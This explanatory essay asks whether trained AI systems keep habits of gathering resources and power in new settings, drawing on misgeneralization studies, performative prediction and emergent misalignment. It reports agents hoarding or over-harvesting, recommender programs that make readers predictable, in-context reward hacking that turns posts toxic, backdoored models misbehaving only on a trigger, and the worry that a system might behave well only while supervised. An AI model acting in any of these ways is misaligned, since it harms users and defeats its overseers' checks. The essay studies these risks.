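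Sharing norms put hoarders at a disadvantage. Suppose that ten hunters each have an independent one-in-four chance of making a kill on any day, that one kill can feed them all, and that meat does not keep overnight. A hunter who eats only what he kills has meat on 25% of days. If all ten share, they have meat on about 94% of days, because they all fail on only about 6%. A hunter who refuses to share one large kill, and is then excluded by the others, loses far more than he gained.

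In a short, closed task, an agent may have no later chance to use what it has saved. Tokens are worthless after the last round of a card game, and a program that sorts one list has no use for extra computing time once the list is sorted. Turner and colleagues likewise point out that, in their example, going left and going right are equally likely to be optimal when only the next reward counts and rewards are independent draws from the same distribution. The result on trained agents also applies only to agents that give enough weight to the future.

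People can also benefit from binding themselves. An employer may pay for a worker's training only if she promises to stay for two years. If she refuses, she remains free to leave but doesn't get the training. A bank may charge less interest to a borrower who pledges a house. In both cases, people get better terms because they give up some of their options. Giving up options can also help people who expect to choose badly, even when nobody else is involved. Someone trying to stop gambling may want to make it impossible for themselves to enter a casino.

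A defender of the rule could reply that the worker is following it, because her promise opens up a new option, the training. That describes her choice fairly, but it comes close to the triviality that Gallow warns about. If we count every successful choice as keeping options open, the rule can never be wrong, and it can't help the worker decide whether to sign.

These exceptions are common enough that "gather resources" can't be a good rule everywhere. "Keep options open" is more general, partly because options can take many forms, including favors and promises. That variety also makes options harder to recognize.

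### The general principle and the learned detector

An agent that understood the principle of preserving resources and options, and could plan, might work out that it should give away the fish or sign the contract. A compiled strategy only responds to cues that used to indicate a resource or an option. The principle may therefore apply in nearly every environment, even though the strategy works reliably only where those cues still indicate the same things.

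Klyubin and colleagues can use one formula to describe the options that sugar gives a bacterium, status gives a chimpanzee and money gives a person, but a bacterium's sensitivity to sugar would not help a person find money. They suggest that a general measure of options may "crystallize" into specialized drives during evolution. An organism with such a drive responds to sugar or status itself, whether or not these still provide options.

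Even an agent that calculates its empowerment relies on a kind of detector. Salge and colleagues distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from its estimate, which depends on how accurately the agent models the world. An agent that mistakes a painted door for a real one will count an option it doesn't have. Unlike an agent following a fixed habit, it can correct its estimate after trying to open the door.

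Two artificial agents show how a rule for gathering resources can fail. The key-collecting agent in the chest game detected keys but not whether they would open anything. Thorstad also describes an agent that Shah and colleagues trained to harvest trees. It learned to chop trees down as quickly as possible where they were plentiful, which led to deforestation in new environments. Leaving some trees uncut would have been the better way to keep wood available.

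Suppose a system learned during programming tasks to claim idle processors whenever a status page listed them. In a bank, holding an unused line of credit in reserve might be just as useful, but the system wouldn't apply the habit because there is no status page to trigger it. On another company's computers, a similar page might trigger the habit even though claiming the processors would only get the system disconnected. Which of these happens depends on whether the system learned to detect a certain kind of page or anything it could use later, so we can't predict it just from knowing that reserves are generally useful.

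If spare resources always took the same form in training, a detector for that form and a detector for spare resources in general would have led to the same behavior, so reward could not have favored one over the other. If they appeared as processors, money, time and favors, a detector for processors alone would have missed most of them. Training would then favor either a broader detector or several narrow ones, one for each form.

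## Does broad training leave an AI system any native environment?

Developers first train the language models behind current AI systems to predict the next word in a large share of what people have written. They then reward the models for good results on many practice tasks, such as fixing programs and running simulated businesses. This training includes spare resources in many forms, such as processors, money, time and favors. One might conclude that such a system has no narrow native environment that new situations could differ from. It is hard to name a subject that is as new to a language model as solar panels are to mayflies.

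If that is right, the narrowness objection and the prediction of misfiring both lose the assumption that systems will face situations unlike those of training. Thorstad argues for something close to this, that goal misgeneralization happens less often and less widely as systems become more capable and meet more environments, "much as it does in humans." Thorstad also asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Asked whether it would infect every living person with tumors to speed up its research, it refused and replied that the point of curing cancer was to end suffering and save lives. Thorstad uses this exchange mainly against the worry that designers will specify the wrong goal, but it also illustrates a benefit of broad training, since a system that knew only oncology would have had no reason to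 bring up suffering.

However, the exchange is weak evidence about new situations, because the tumor example comes from a well-known book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and people have discussed similar dilemmas for years. The comparison with humans is also mixed. People who know exactly why sugar is bad for them still like it, and their wider experience helps them manage the liking but doesn't remove it.

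### Frequencies, combinations and roles

A native environment includes how often each type of case occurs, so a list of the topics in a training set isn't enough to describe it. A system that gets 99% of its training cases right could still fail on every case of a type that makes up 1% of them. If a type makes up one case in 10,000, failing on all of them raises the overall error rate by only 0.01 percentage points, and training does little to correct the failures.

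Familiar things can also occur in unfamiliar combinations. If training covered 10,000 separate elements, such as professions, tools and kinds of request, they would form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three, and most of those groups would never have come up. Often this doesn't matter. Someone who can cook rice and speak Portuguese needs no special practice to cook rice in Lisbon. It matters when the combination changes what one should do, as with bleach and ammonia, two ordinary cleaning products that produce a poisonous gas when mixed.

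The number of training situations can therefore be misleading. The agent that ran past the coin had trained on 100,000 levels, but it learned nothing from them about where else a coin might be. Broad training helps with a later change only if it varied the feature that changes, or something closely related to it.

A subject that is familiar from training can also come up in a new task. A language model has read many accounts of running a company, but in the first stage of training its task was to predict the words of those accounts, which is different from deciding whom to hire and dealing with the consequences. The later practice tasks narrow this gap, because the model acts and its reward depends on the outcome.

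### A bound on error in a new domain

In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), Shai Ben-David, John Blitzer and colleagues worked out how badly a learned rule can do when the cases change. Their result applies to rules that sort cases into two classes:

error in the new domain ≤ error in the training domain + d + λ

The distance d measures how much the two domains differ for this kind of learner. Any two rules the learner could have ended up with disagree at some rate in each domain, and d is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair of rules. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors in the two domains that any single rule could achieve.

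The proof compares the learned rule with the rule that has the lowest total, called "the best rule" here. In the new domain, the learned rule can be wrong only where the best rule is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree there at most d more often than in training, where they disagree only when at least one of them is wrong. Adding these amounts gives the bound.

Suppose a school wants to use a spam filter that was trained on office email and misclassifies 2% of it. If d is 0.05, and some rule would misclassify 1% of office email and 2% of school email, then λ is 0.03. The filter will misclassify at most 10% of the school's email.

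The claim that broadly trained systems have no native environment amounts to saying that d and λ are small for every domain such a system will enter. The bound shows what someone making this claim would have to establish, but it does little to establish it:

- It gives only an upper limit. If d is 0.6, the bound permits an error above 60%, but the filter might still make no mistakes at all.
- Nobody can calculate λ without knowing the right answers in the new domain. Suppose that a hospital's patients stay the same but a new drug makes low blood pressure harmless. The patients' measurements look as they always did, so d is zero, but the old rule now gives the wrong answer.
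- The distance grows with the variety of rules that the learner could have learned. A large neural network can learn so many that d may be close to its maximum of 1 even for domains that look similar to us.
- All mistakes count equally, which would not help someone gathering mushrooms.

Adding school email to the training set would reduce the distance. It would not help with messages that are spam in an office but welcome in a school, unless the filter could distinguish the two settings. Estimating d also requires a sample of cases from the new domain, which is unavailable if no AI system has entered that domain.

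### Common and rare tasks in language models

Without a useful bound, researchers can look for signs that a broadly trained model still does best on what was common in its training. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) borrowed from biology the method of studying a system through the problem that shaped it. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, store thousands of seeds a year and have to find them months later, and they do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely much less on stored seeds. Language models are trained mainly to predict the next word of internet text, so McCoy and colleagues expected them to do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the right answer was a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

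Simple ciphers show the effect. Moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet is no harder than moving it 12 places, but the 13-place cipher is over 100 times more common online. GPT-4, then a leading model, correctly decoded a 13-place sentence saying that something had not been planned from the beginning. When the same sentence was in the 12-place cipher, it answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer was fluent English, so a reader who didn't know the original might not have noticed the mistake.

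| What GPT-4 had to do | What varied | Correct in the likelier case | Correct in the less likely case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | How likely the answer is as text | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | How likely the answer is as text | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | How common the version of Pig Latin is | 42% | 23% |
| Encode text in the 13-place cipher | How likely the original text is | 21% | 11% |

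McCoy and colleagues compare these failures to the human appetite for sweet and fatty food. Letters, alphabets and ciphers had all appeared many times in the model's training data, so the rare tasks contained no new elements and differed from common ones only in frequency.

Newer methods have weakened this effect. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests with o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. o1 did about as well on the original rare versions of the tasks as on the common ones. The difference came back when they made the tasks harder. For example, when all the words in a list began with *i*, o1 was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Its accuracy in decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

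o1 scored 100% when it formed acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when it used the second letters, but the rarer second-letter task took far more reasoning. Current models would probably get nearly all of these puzzles right, so scores alone might no longer show whether rare tasks are harder for them. McCoy and colleagues also suggest getting around the difficulty with rare tasks by letting a model run computer code, since a short program shifts letters by 12 places as reliably as by 13.

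### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

A system that does well across a wide range may have learned a general procedure, or many narrow rules that together cover the range. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested which is true of language models that do arithmetic. They studied four models answering short problems such as 226 − 68. To see which parts of a model mattered, they replaced one part's output with its output from a different problem and checked how far the model's answer shifted.

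About 200 units in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce the right answers. Most of these units followed simple rules. One became active for subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Some others became active when the first number was even. No single rule gives the answer to 226 − 68, but many rules each raise the score of 158 a little, until it is the highest. Nikankin and colleagues could describe 91% of the most important units with such rules, and they call the arrangement a "bag of heuristics."

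They then switched off all the units that followed a particular rule. On problems that the rule applied to, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. Other rules still supported the right answer, so accuracy didn't fall to zero. In one model, switching off 25 well-matched units per layer removed nearly all of its accuracy.

Problems that the model got wrong matched more rules, on average, than those it got right, but the rules together gave slightly less support to the correct answer. The mistakes therefore did not come from a lack of applicable rules. This matters for the narrowness objection because a system with many narrow habits will probably have some that are active in almost any situation. How well it does then depends on their combined effect.

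These models were trained on an enormous amount of arithmetic without acquiring the general method that children learn for subtracting numbers of any length. But the finding is limited because the models were fairly small or old, answered without writing out any steps, and processed numbers of up to three digits as single symbols. Nikankin and colleagues note that models which process one digit at a time might work differently. A model that writes out its steps can also follow the children's method, whatever rules it uses for each step.

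### Training on ever more tasks

Some researchers have tried to produce general skill by training agents on a practically endless supply of tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), a paper from DeepMind, describes XLand, a simulated world in which software generates both the landscapes and the games. The agents trained on about 700,000 games in 4,000 landscapes, and the training system kept selecting tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for them. They could then play some games they had not trained on, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. When an agent had no ready solution, it often moved objects around until something worked.

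*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), a later DeepMind paper, built on this work. Its agent got several attempts at each new task, so it benefited from exploring in the first attempts and using what it found in later ones. It learned to solve unfamiliar tasks within minutes, about as quickly as people did. SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, combines this line of work with a language model. It follows instructions in commercial video games and transfers some of its skills to games it did not train on.

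Unlike an agent that has only stored responses, these agents try things out and remember what works. Training can store this strategy too, and it depends much less on particular cues than a habit of collecting keys does. It still suits some environments better than others. In XLand, an experiment takes little effort, the result is visible almost at once, and a bad attempt does no lasting damage.

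The tasks were also less varied than one might expect from their number. Every XLand game used the same physics and the same few kinds of object, with goals such as getting a purple cube near a yellow sphere. The agents' native environment was the full range of games the software could generate, weighted by how often it generated each kind. The unfamiliar games came from within that range or close to it. Commercial video games are a harder test, although they are still games with a screen and a set of controls.

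### What an adaptable agent must have learned

There is a theoretical reason to think some broadly trained systems will transfer to new environments. A farmer who knows that low air pressure causes both rain and a low barometer reading will ignore the barometer when a child has pushed the needle down. Knowing these causes lets the farmer adapt to many changes, including new ones. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove the converse in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. If an agent chooses well after each of a large set of changes to its environment, one can reconstruct from its choices the causes and probabilities that affect its success.

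Suppose the farmer covers the hay whenever it is more likely than not to get wet, and it rains on 80% of days with a low reading. An observer who doesn't know this figure could discover it with a lottery. With probability q the weather takes its course, and otherwise a canopy keeps the field dry. On a day with a low reading, the hay gets wet with probability 0.8 × q, so the farmer starts covering it when q exceeds 0.625. From this threshold, the observer can calculate that the chance of rain is 0.5/0.625, or 0.8.

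The observer then repeats the lottery on days when somebody has pushed the needle down by hand and told the farmer. The farmer now covers the hay only when q exceeds about 0.83, which implies a 60% chance of rain. If it rains on 60% of all days, the observer can conclude that moving the needle has no effect on the rain. The proof uses mixtures of changes in much the same way. Richens and Everitt also show that an agent whose choices are slightly worse than optimal must have learned a slightly less accurate causal model.

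This result only partly supports the claim about broad training. It describes what an agent must have learned if it adapts well to enough changes, but it doesn't show that training on a lot of text and many tasks will produce such an agent. The theorem also assumes that the agent chooses well for each change, as if someone had told it what changed. But an agent can know about a change and still choose badly, as the commuter did when she turned left despite knowing that her office had moved.

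The theorem also does not establish that the agent plans. It shows only that the agent's choices must contain the causal information, however the agent makes them. An enormous table that stored the right response to every possible change would meet this condition, and it would be a compiled strategy. No real system could store such a table for a complicated world, so planning from a causal model is the more likely way to meet the condition, but this inference depends on storage limits that are not part of the proof.

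The most serious restriction for the question of power is that the agent's decisions must not affect the environment, which is true of predicting the weather but not of seizing a company. *General agents contain world models* (2025) goes further and considers agents whose actions change their environment. An agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict the effects of its actions, but an agent with only one-step goals can behave perfectly without learning how its environment changes.

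The second result is relevant to power because the benefits of power usually come many steps later. A system that pursues distant goals competently has therefore likely learned a good deal about what resources and influence do. But the theorem applies to a single environment with fixed rules, so a system could have an accurate model of the simulated companies it practiced on and still be wrong about real ones.

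### Benchmarks and real work

If broad training had left AI systems no narrow native environment, systems that do equally well on standard tests should also do about equally well on ordinary work. The research organization Epoch AI has tested this with tasks its own staff do, such as designing charts and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October 2026 round, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch would expect an employee to meet. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones.

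In a small experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra allowed them so little text for their answers that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented this as a major finding about what those models could do. Each part of the task was familiar, but GPT-6 Astra failed to recognize that its own setup had caused the surprising result.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November, and none met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, 17 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.2, although these two newer models had roughly tied for first place on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. Hong and colleagues had pointed out in October that developers sometimes train models for benchmarks, as schools prepare students for the SAT. If so, benchmark questions are a heavily trained part of a model's native environment.

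AI systems fall further short on paid freelance work, though the gap is shrinking quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test in which human judges compare AI work with a professional's on projects such as architecture and animation. When the test came out, the best AI system matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. The remaining weaknesses may also be getting harder to predict. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the newest models are still well behind people in parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors.

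It isn't clear how much of this is mismatch. Real work may be harder than benchmark questions for people as well as machines. The Epoch test also takes place in the native environment of Epoch's employees, who have spent years learning what their colleagues want. An able economist from another institute might fail it in her first week. The cipher experiment separated mismatch from difficulty better because its two versions were equally difficult and differed only in how common they were. Researchers could make a similar comparison between jobs that skilled newcomers find equally hard but that appear in training at very different rates.

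### What training can hardly contain

However many tasks developers add, some kinds of situation will remain rare or absent:

- **Years of work without supervision.** Training by reward requires something to judge the results, and a task that takes a year produces one final result a year. A simulation can run faster, but only by leaving out most of what happens in a year.
- **Real power on a large scale.** No government would let a half-trained system run its central bank, and training would require thousands of attempts.
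- **Mistakes that nobody can undo.** Trainers can restart a game after a disaster, but not a city's water supply.
- **A world full of equally capable AI systems**, along with whatever changes those systems have made to it.

Training text contains a great deal about people with great power, such as emperors, generals and finance ministers, and about what became of them. Practice tasks can also include power on a small scale, such as control of a budget or a team of other programs. Human careers provide some support for relying on such preparation. Nobody has practiced being prime minister before becoming one, but many people do the job adequately after running a department or a town.

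Small-scale power resembles large-scale power in many ways, since budgets are limited and people remember how they were treated. But a mayor answers to courts, voters and a national government, and a system in training has people who can stop the run. Power and supervision therefore always occur together in training, much as the color yellow and the diagonal line did for the agent in the maze. One system might learn to use power well, and another to use it well only while somebody can step in. Both would behave the same way in training, so reward could not favor either one. Developers can try to break the connection by hiding the supervision in some tasks, but this helps only if the system doesn't detect the supervision.

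## Agents that change the environment they were shaped by

In most of the cases so far, including the mayflies at the solar panels and the commuter whose office moved, something outside the agent changed its environment. But many agents also change their own surroundings, and an AI system with real power would change them a great deal. When an agent's own actions change the situations it meets, the change is called self-induced distribution shift.

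*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses programs that predict car crashes to illustrate the difference between changes from outside and changes a program causes itself. A program trained on summer data faces a change from outside when it is used on snowy roads, since the snow would have fallen anyway. A program that warns drivers of imminent collisions changes its own data if the warnings prevent the crashes it predicts.

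To attribute a change in the environment to an agent, we need to know whether it would have happened without the agent, and records alone often can't show this. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) examines how people's requests to language models change after the models are released, and how they vary by time, place and type of user. Some of that change presumably comes from the news, and some from people learning what the models are good at.

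### Niche construction and the adaptive-lag dispute

Biologists use the term niche construction for the ways organisms modify their surroundings. Termites build mounds with thick walls that keep the larvae inside within a narrow range of temperatures, whatever the weather. Earthworms descend from aquatic animals, and their bodies are still suited to life in water. They can live on land with these bodies because their burrowing changes the soil so that they can draw in large amounts of water, which recreates some of the conditions their ancestors lived in.

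*Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis* (Laland and Brown, 2006) uses such cases to challenge evolutionary psychologists, including Tooby and Cosmides. Every species has some adaptive lag (a mismatch between its behavior and current selection pressures) because evolution takes time. Many evolutionary psychologists think the lag is unusually large in humans because technology has changed their world so quickly. Laland and Brown give three reasons to doubt this.

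People build their world to suit themselves. A cup is useful to few animals except those with a skilled hand that can reach the mouth. Air conditioning, like our ancestors' fires and shelters, keeps the temperature within the range that human bodies tolerate. A city looks nothing like the African savanna, but it may make similar demands on the people who live there.

Their second reason is that when people's changes to their environment cause problems, people often solve them through cultural change before genetic change is needed. Crowded towns exposed people to measles, smallpox and typhoid, and people eventually responded with drains, sewage plants and clean water. Reading and other close work made some children nearsighted, and glasses now make up for most of the harm.

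Finally, where culture does not solve the problem, genes may change faster than biologists used to think. Laland and Brown cite a review of 63 studies of natural selection. At the median strength it found, selection would shift a trait by one standard deviation in 25 generations, or about 500 years in humans, if it kept acting in the same direction. In West Africa, some yam growers cleared patches of forest, which left standing water where mosquitoes bred. Malaria spread, and so did the sickle-cell gene, which protects people who carry a single copy against malaria. Related groups that farmed differently did not show the same increase in the gene.

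The main example is the evolution of milk digestion in adults. A comparison across cultures found that dairy farming came before the spread of the genes for digesting milk, although biologists once thought the genes might have spread first. Keeping cows is a learned practice with no gene for it, and it changed which genes were useful.

Laland and Brown point to population growth as evidence that modern behavior is still mostly adaptive. If people were badly suited to the world they had built, their numbers should have fallen. Instead, their numbers rose enormously after farming and medicine spread, even though these are among the biggest differences between modern and ancestral life.

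This is good evidence against the idea that people are hopelessly out of place in modern societies, but it measures only the total effect of everything people do. Vaccines can save so many children that the population grows even if dozens of old habits now do harm. Laland and Brown themselves accept the taste for sugar as an exception. They also described industrial societies as having roughly stable populations, but birth rates in many countries have since fallen far below replacement level.

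Laland, Kendal and Brown (2007), in *The Niche Construction Perspective*, cite early searches of the human genome that found nearly two thousand genes with signs of strong recent selection, many of them active in the brain or the immune system. They also list five major challenges that humans have faced in the last 100,000 years. Humans created four of these, including farming, dense settlement and living close to animals that carry disease, and the fifth was the ice age. However, rapid selection is also a sign of lag, because a gene spreads this way only while people without it are leaving fewer descendants.

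Laland and four critics later wrote *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014) to set out exactly where they disagreed. In it, the skeptics give a different account of the milk example. They argue that dairy farming changed the environment, as a change in climate might have, and that natural selection, rather than the farming itself, then adapted people to the result.

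The skeptics mainly object that niche construction includes every effect an organism has on its surroundings, and that many of these effects are harmful. For example, parasites competing inside one host may take so much from it that it dies sooner. Natural selection tends to keep genes that help and remove genes that hurt, but the skeptics see no similar process that filters niche construction.

Laland replies that genes and learning guide how animals change their surroundings, and that selection or experience would have removed this guidance if it usually did harm. Laland claims only that the effects are usually beneficial in the short term, and accepts that they can build up until a change that helped one generation harms a later one.

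This reply works well for changes that a species has made many times before. Termites that built bad mounds, for example, left few descendants. The reply gives much less reason for confidence about a new kind of change, because selection has not had a chance to remove the harmful versions. Both sides agree that researchers could in principle test whether niche construction improves fit on average, but they disagree about how hard that would be.

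### When a prediction changes what it predicts

Statisticians have formalized this problem mathematically. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, if a bank charges a customer a high interest rate because it predicts that they may default on a loan, the high rate makes the loan harder to repay and default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, traces the word to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance changes the world instead of describing it, as when someone makes a promise by saying "I promise."

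When the environment changes, people usually retrain their predictive models on new data. Retraining once on enough data may be sufficient if the change came from outside and is over. But if the model caused the change, the retrained model will cause another and may need retraining again.

Perdomo and colleagues give a simple example. A model makes a single prediction, t, and the outcome then moves to

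1 + e · t

where e is the strength of the world's response. Retraining sets the next prediction equal to the latest outcome. The table shows what happens if the first prediction is 0.

| Times retrained | Prediction if e = 0.5 | Prediction if e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 8.125 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 13.19 |

With e = 0.5, the predictions converge on 2. A prediction of 2 produces an outcome of 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so it is correct and retraining does not change it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a prediction performatively stable. With e = 1.5, each retraining multiplies the error by 1.5, so the predictions diverge.

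The second case also has a stable prediction, 1/(1 − e) = −2, which produces an outcome of −2. But retraining doesn't lead to it. A model that starts at −2.1 moves to −2.15, then to −2.225, and keeps falling. Someone who knew the formula could choose −2 immediately, so an agent that understands its own influence may find a stable prediction that it couldn't reach just by adjusting to recent results.

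Perdomo and colleagues prove a more general condition. Let ε be the most that the data can shift when the model's settings change by one unit. Retraining converges on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here γ measures how sharply the model's error curves around its lowest point, and β limits how quickly the slope of the error can change when the settings or the data change. In the example, γ and β are equal, so the response must be weaker than 1, or retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank whose applicants adjust their records, such as the number of credit lines they have open, to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants could adjust their records only slightly, but did not settle when they could adjust them a lot.

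A stable model may still be a bad one. Suppose 5% of a bank's customers default when it charges low rates, and 20% when it charges high ones. If the bank expects 20% to default, it charges high rates and is right. If it expects 5%, it charges low rates and is also right, but its customers are much better off. Retraining will not move the bank from one situation to the other, because its predictions are accurate in both. Stability guarantees little even about accuracy. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the least accurate model available, when each model is judged on the data that results from using it.

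### Learning to change one's own data

The models discussed so far influenced their data by accident. But such influence may also improve a system's score, and training may then reinforce it. A news site's program scored on how well it predicts clicks can do better by understanding its readers or by making them more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to make readers more predictable "hidden" if the program would not learn to act on it, however long it trained. They wanted to know what might reveal such an incentive.

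In one test, a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on its previous choice. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but loses a full point in the next, so a program that always defects averages −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the program to learn only from the current round's reward, so it should defect. Defecting is the good result here because they wanted the program to ignore any chance to improve its next situation by giving up reward now, which is what cooperating does.

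With a basic learning method, programs almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. The rewards stayed the same, but the programs now often cooperated, especially in large populations. Cooperating improved a copy's own next round, so copies that happened to cooperate scored well and spread. Q-learning, another common method, produced cooperation 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs without any copying.

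A similar effect appeared on a simulated news site. The simulated readers became more interested in whatever topic the program put at the top, and those who disliked the top article visited less often. Population-based training made the program accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further. This extra drift occurred only with programs whose accuracy was above 60%. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of reader.

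Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving programs between copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. That worked in the simple tests but not on the news site. This is early evidence from toy systems, whose readers changed because the researchers programmed them to. It shows that changing the training method can lead a system to exploit its influence even if its reward stays the same, but not how large the effect would be on a real site.

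Language models can enter feedback loops without further training, because their outputs may return to them as input. Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. In one experiment, a model wrote posts for Twitter, saw its earlier posts and tried to make them more engaging. The posts became more engaging over time, but they also became more toxic, which nobody had asked for.

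That experiment had no real audience, but *MoltNet* (2026) studied agents that did, on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents. The 45,886 agents with positive scores from other members tended to post more after their most popular post. Their posts also matched their stated personas less well after the agents received many upvotes, and agents with higher scores drifted more. The upvotes were not assigned at random, so some of these agents might have drifted without them.

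Models also influence later models by producing text that ends up in training data. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) reports that, in experiments, training models repeatedly on such text did more harm when the original human text had a varied vocabulary, and less when it was high-quality or covered a wide range of meanings. Political bias grew, shrank or reversed, depending on the political lean of the human text. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) treats systems that generate and select their own training data as a case of performative prediction, and notes that estimation errors in early models affect the data later models learn from.

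### How gaining power can restore or destroy fit

An agent that changes its environment may make it suit the agent's habits better, as termites do. But the agent's success may also lead it into situations it had not faced when its habits formed, as farming led people to live in towns with typhoid. Both outcomes become more likely as the agent gains power.

Power helps an agent restore fit because it lets the agent recreate the conditions its habits need. A rich retired diplomat who speaks only English can move to Jakarta and hire staff who speak English, while a poor migrant there has to learn Indonesian. Similarly, an AI system that learned to claim idle processors from a certain status page might gain enough control over a new workplace to set up the same page there. Its habit would then work in a place where, according to the narrowness objection, nothing should trigger it.

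But power also changes how strongly the environment responds to an agent. A wheat merchant might expect next month's price to equal the latest one, much like the one-line rule that outperformed Google Flu Trends. She buys more wheat when she expects a higher price, and her buying pushes the price up. If the price follows Perdomo and colleagues' formula and each warehouse she owns adds 0.01 to e, then with one warehouse she hardly affects the market, and her forecasts settle at about 1.01. With 50 warehouses they settle at 2, and with 150 they keep rising until she runs out of money. She uses the same rule throughout. It worked while she was too small to move the market, and the profits from it paid for the warehouses.

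Authority can have the same effect even when the agent owns nothing. Krueger and colleagues mention a model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The prediction was accurate because doctors had been treating those patients more aggressively. The model's rule worked as long as it had no influence on treatment. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed less care, patients with asthma would lose the treatment that had kept them safe.

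Other agents also respond to an agent's power. Laland and colleagues describe how antibiotic use favors resistant bacteria, which can eventually lead people to avoid antibiotics. A merchant who owns 150 warehouses may attract competitors, regulators and thieves who would take little notice of a merchant with one.

A powerful agent can also find it harder to notice that its rules are failing. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, prove that there is a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. In the worst case they consider, the people an agent observes behave as it predicted, while the wider population does the opposite. For example, an app's existing users might come to like what it recommends, while the same recommendations put off potential users.

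Which effect is stronger depends partly on how quickly the agent discovers its mistakes and how much it changes its environment between corrections. Someone in a cold room feels the cold at once and can light a fire. When a factory pollutes a river, the harm may take decades to appear, and by then a town may depend on the factory. Slow expansion helps because it gives an agent time to adjust at each size. The merchant could have noticed at 80 warehouses that prices were taking much longer to settle, but not if she had gone from 10 to 150 in a week.

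It also matters whether the agent controls the conditions that made its habit useful or only the cues that trigger it. The diplomat's staff do understand English, so speaking English still gets things done. If the AI system copied its old status page but the processors listed there belonged to a hospital, the page would still trigger the habit of claiming processors, and claiming these would do harm. The program on the simulated news site also restored a kind of fit, because it predicted clicks better once it had one predictable type of reader, but its designers had wanted it to understand the readers it already had.

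An agent is also more likely to regain its fit with an environment it has changed if it has long experience with that kind of change, as termites have with mounds. An AI system could get such experience with arranging a workspace by doing thousands of practice tasks. Training can hardly give it comparable practice at running a country, so its habits for gaining power could succeed many times and then put it in a position where none of them had been tested.

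## How far trained tendencies spread in current AI systems

Researchers can test whether a tendency spreads beyond the task where it formed by training a language model on one narrow task and then asking it about something else. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, by giving the finished model extra training on 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for computer code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw.

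The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but its behavior also changed in conversations unrelated to programming. On eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, compared with none of the original model's. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) mention answers that recommended violence as a way to get quick cash and called for the end of humanity. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

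Insecure code can't be the whole reason that models trained on it become misaligned on unrelated tasks. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that this did not happen in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. It seems to matter that, in the examples that did cause misalignment, the assistant was harming a user who had not asked for insecure code and did not suspect it.

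Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code only when a marker appeared in the request. These models gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code about half the time when the marker was present and almost never when it was absent. The tendency had spread across subjects but still depended on the marker, so a tester who didn't know about it would have found nothing wrong.

### How the effect fades with distance

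Other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular tastes in art and music. Domingues and colleagues point out that most of these studies measured it the original way, sometimes with fewer than ten questions. A language model judges the answers, and the measured rate of misalignment changes with the judge and the cut-off used. A model that has only become worse at answering questions can also look misaligned.

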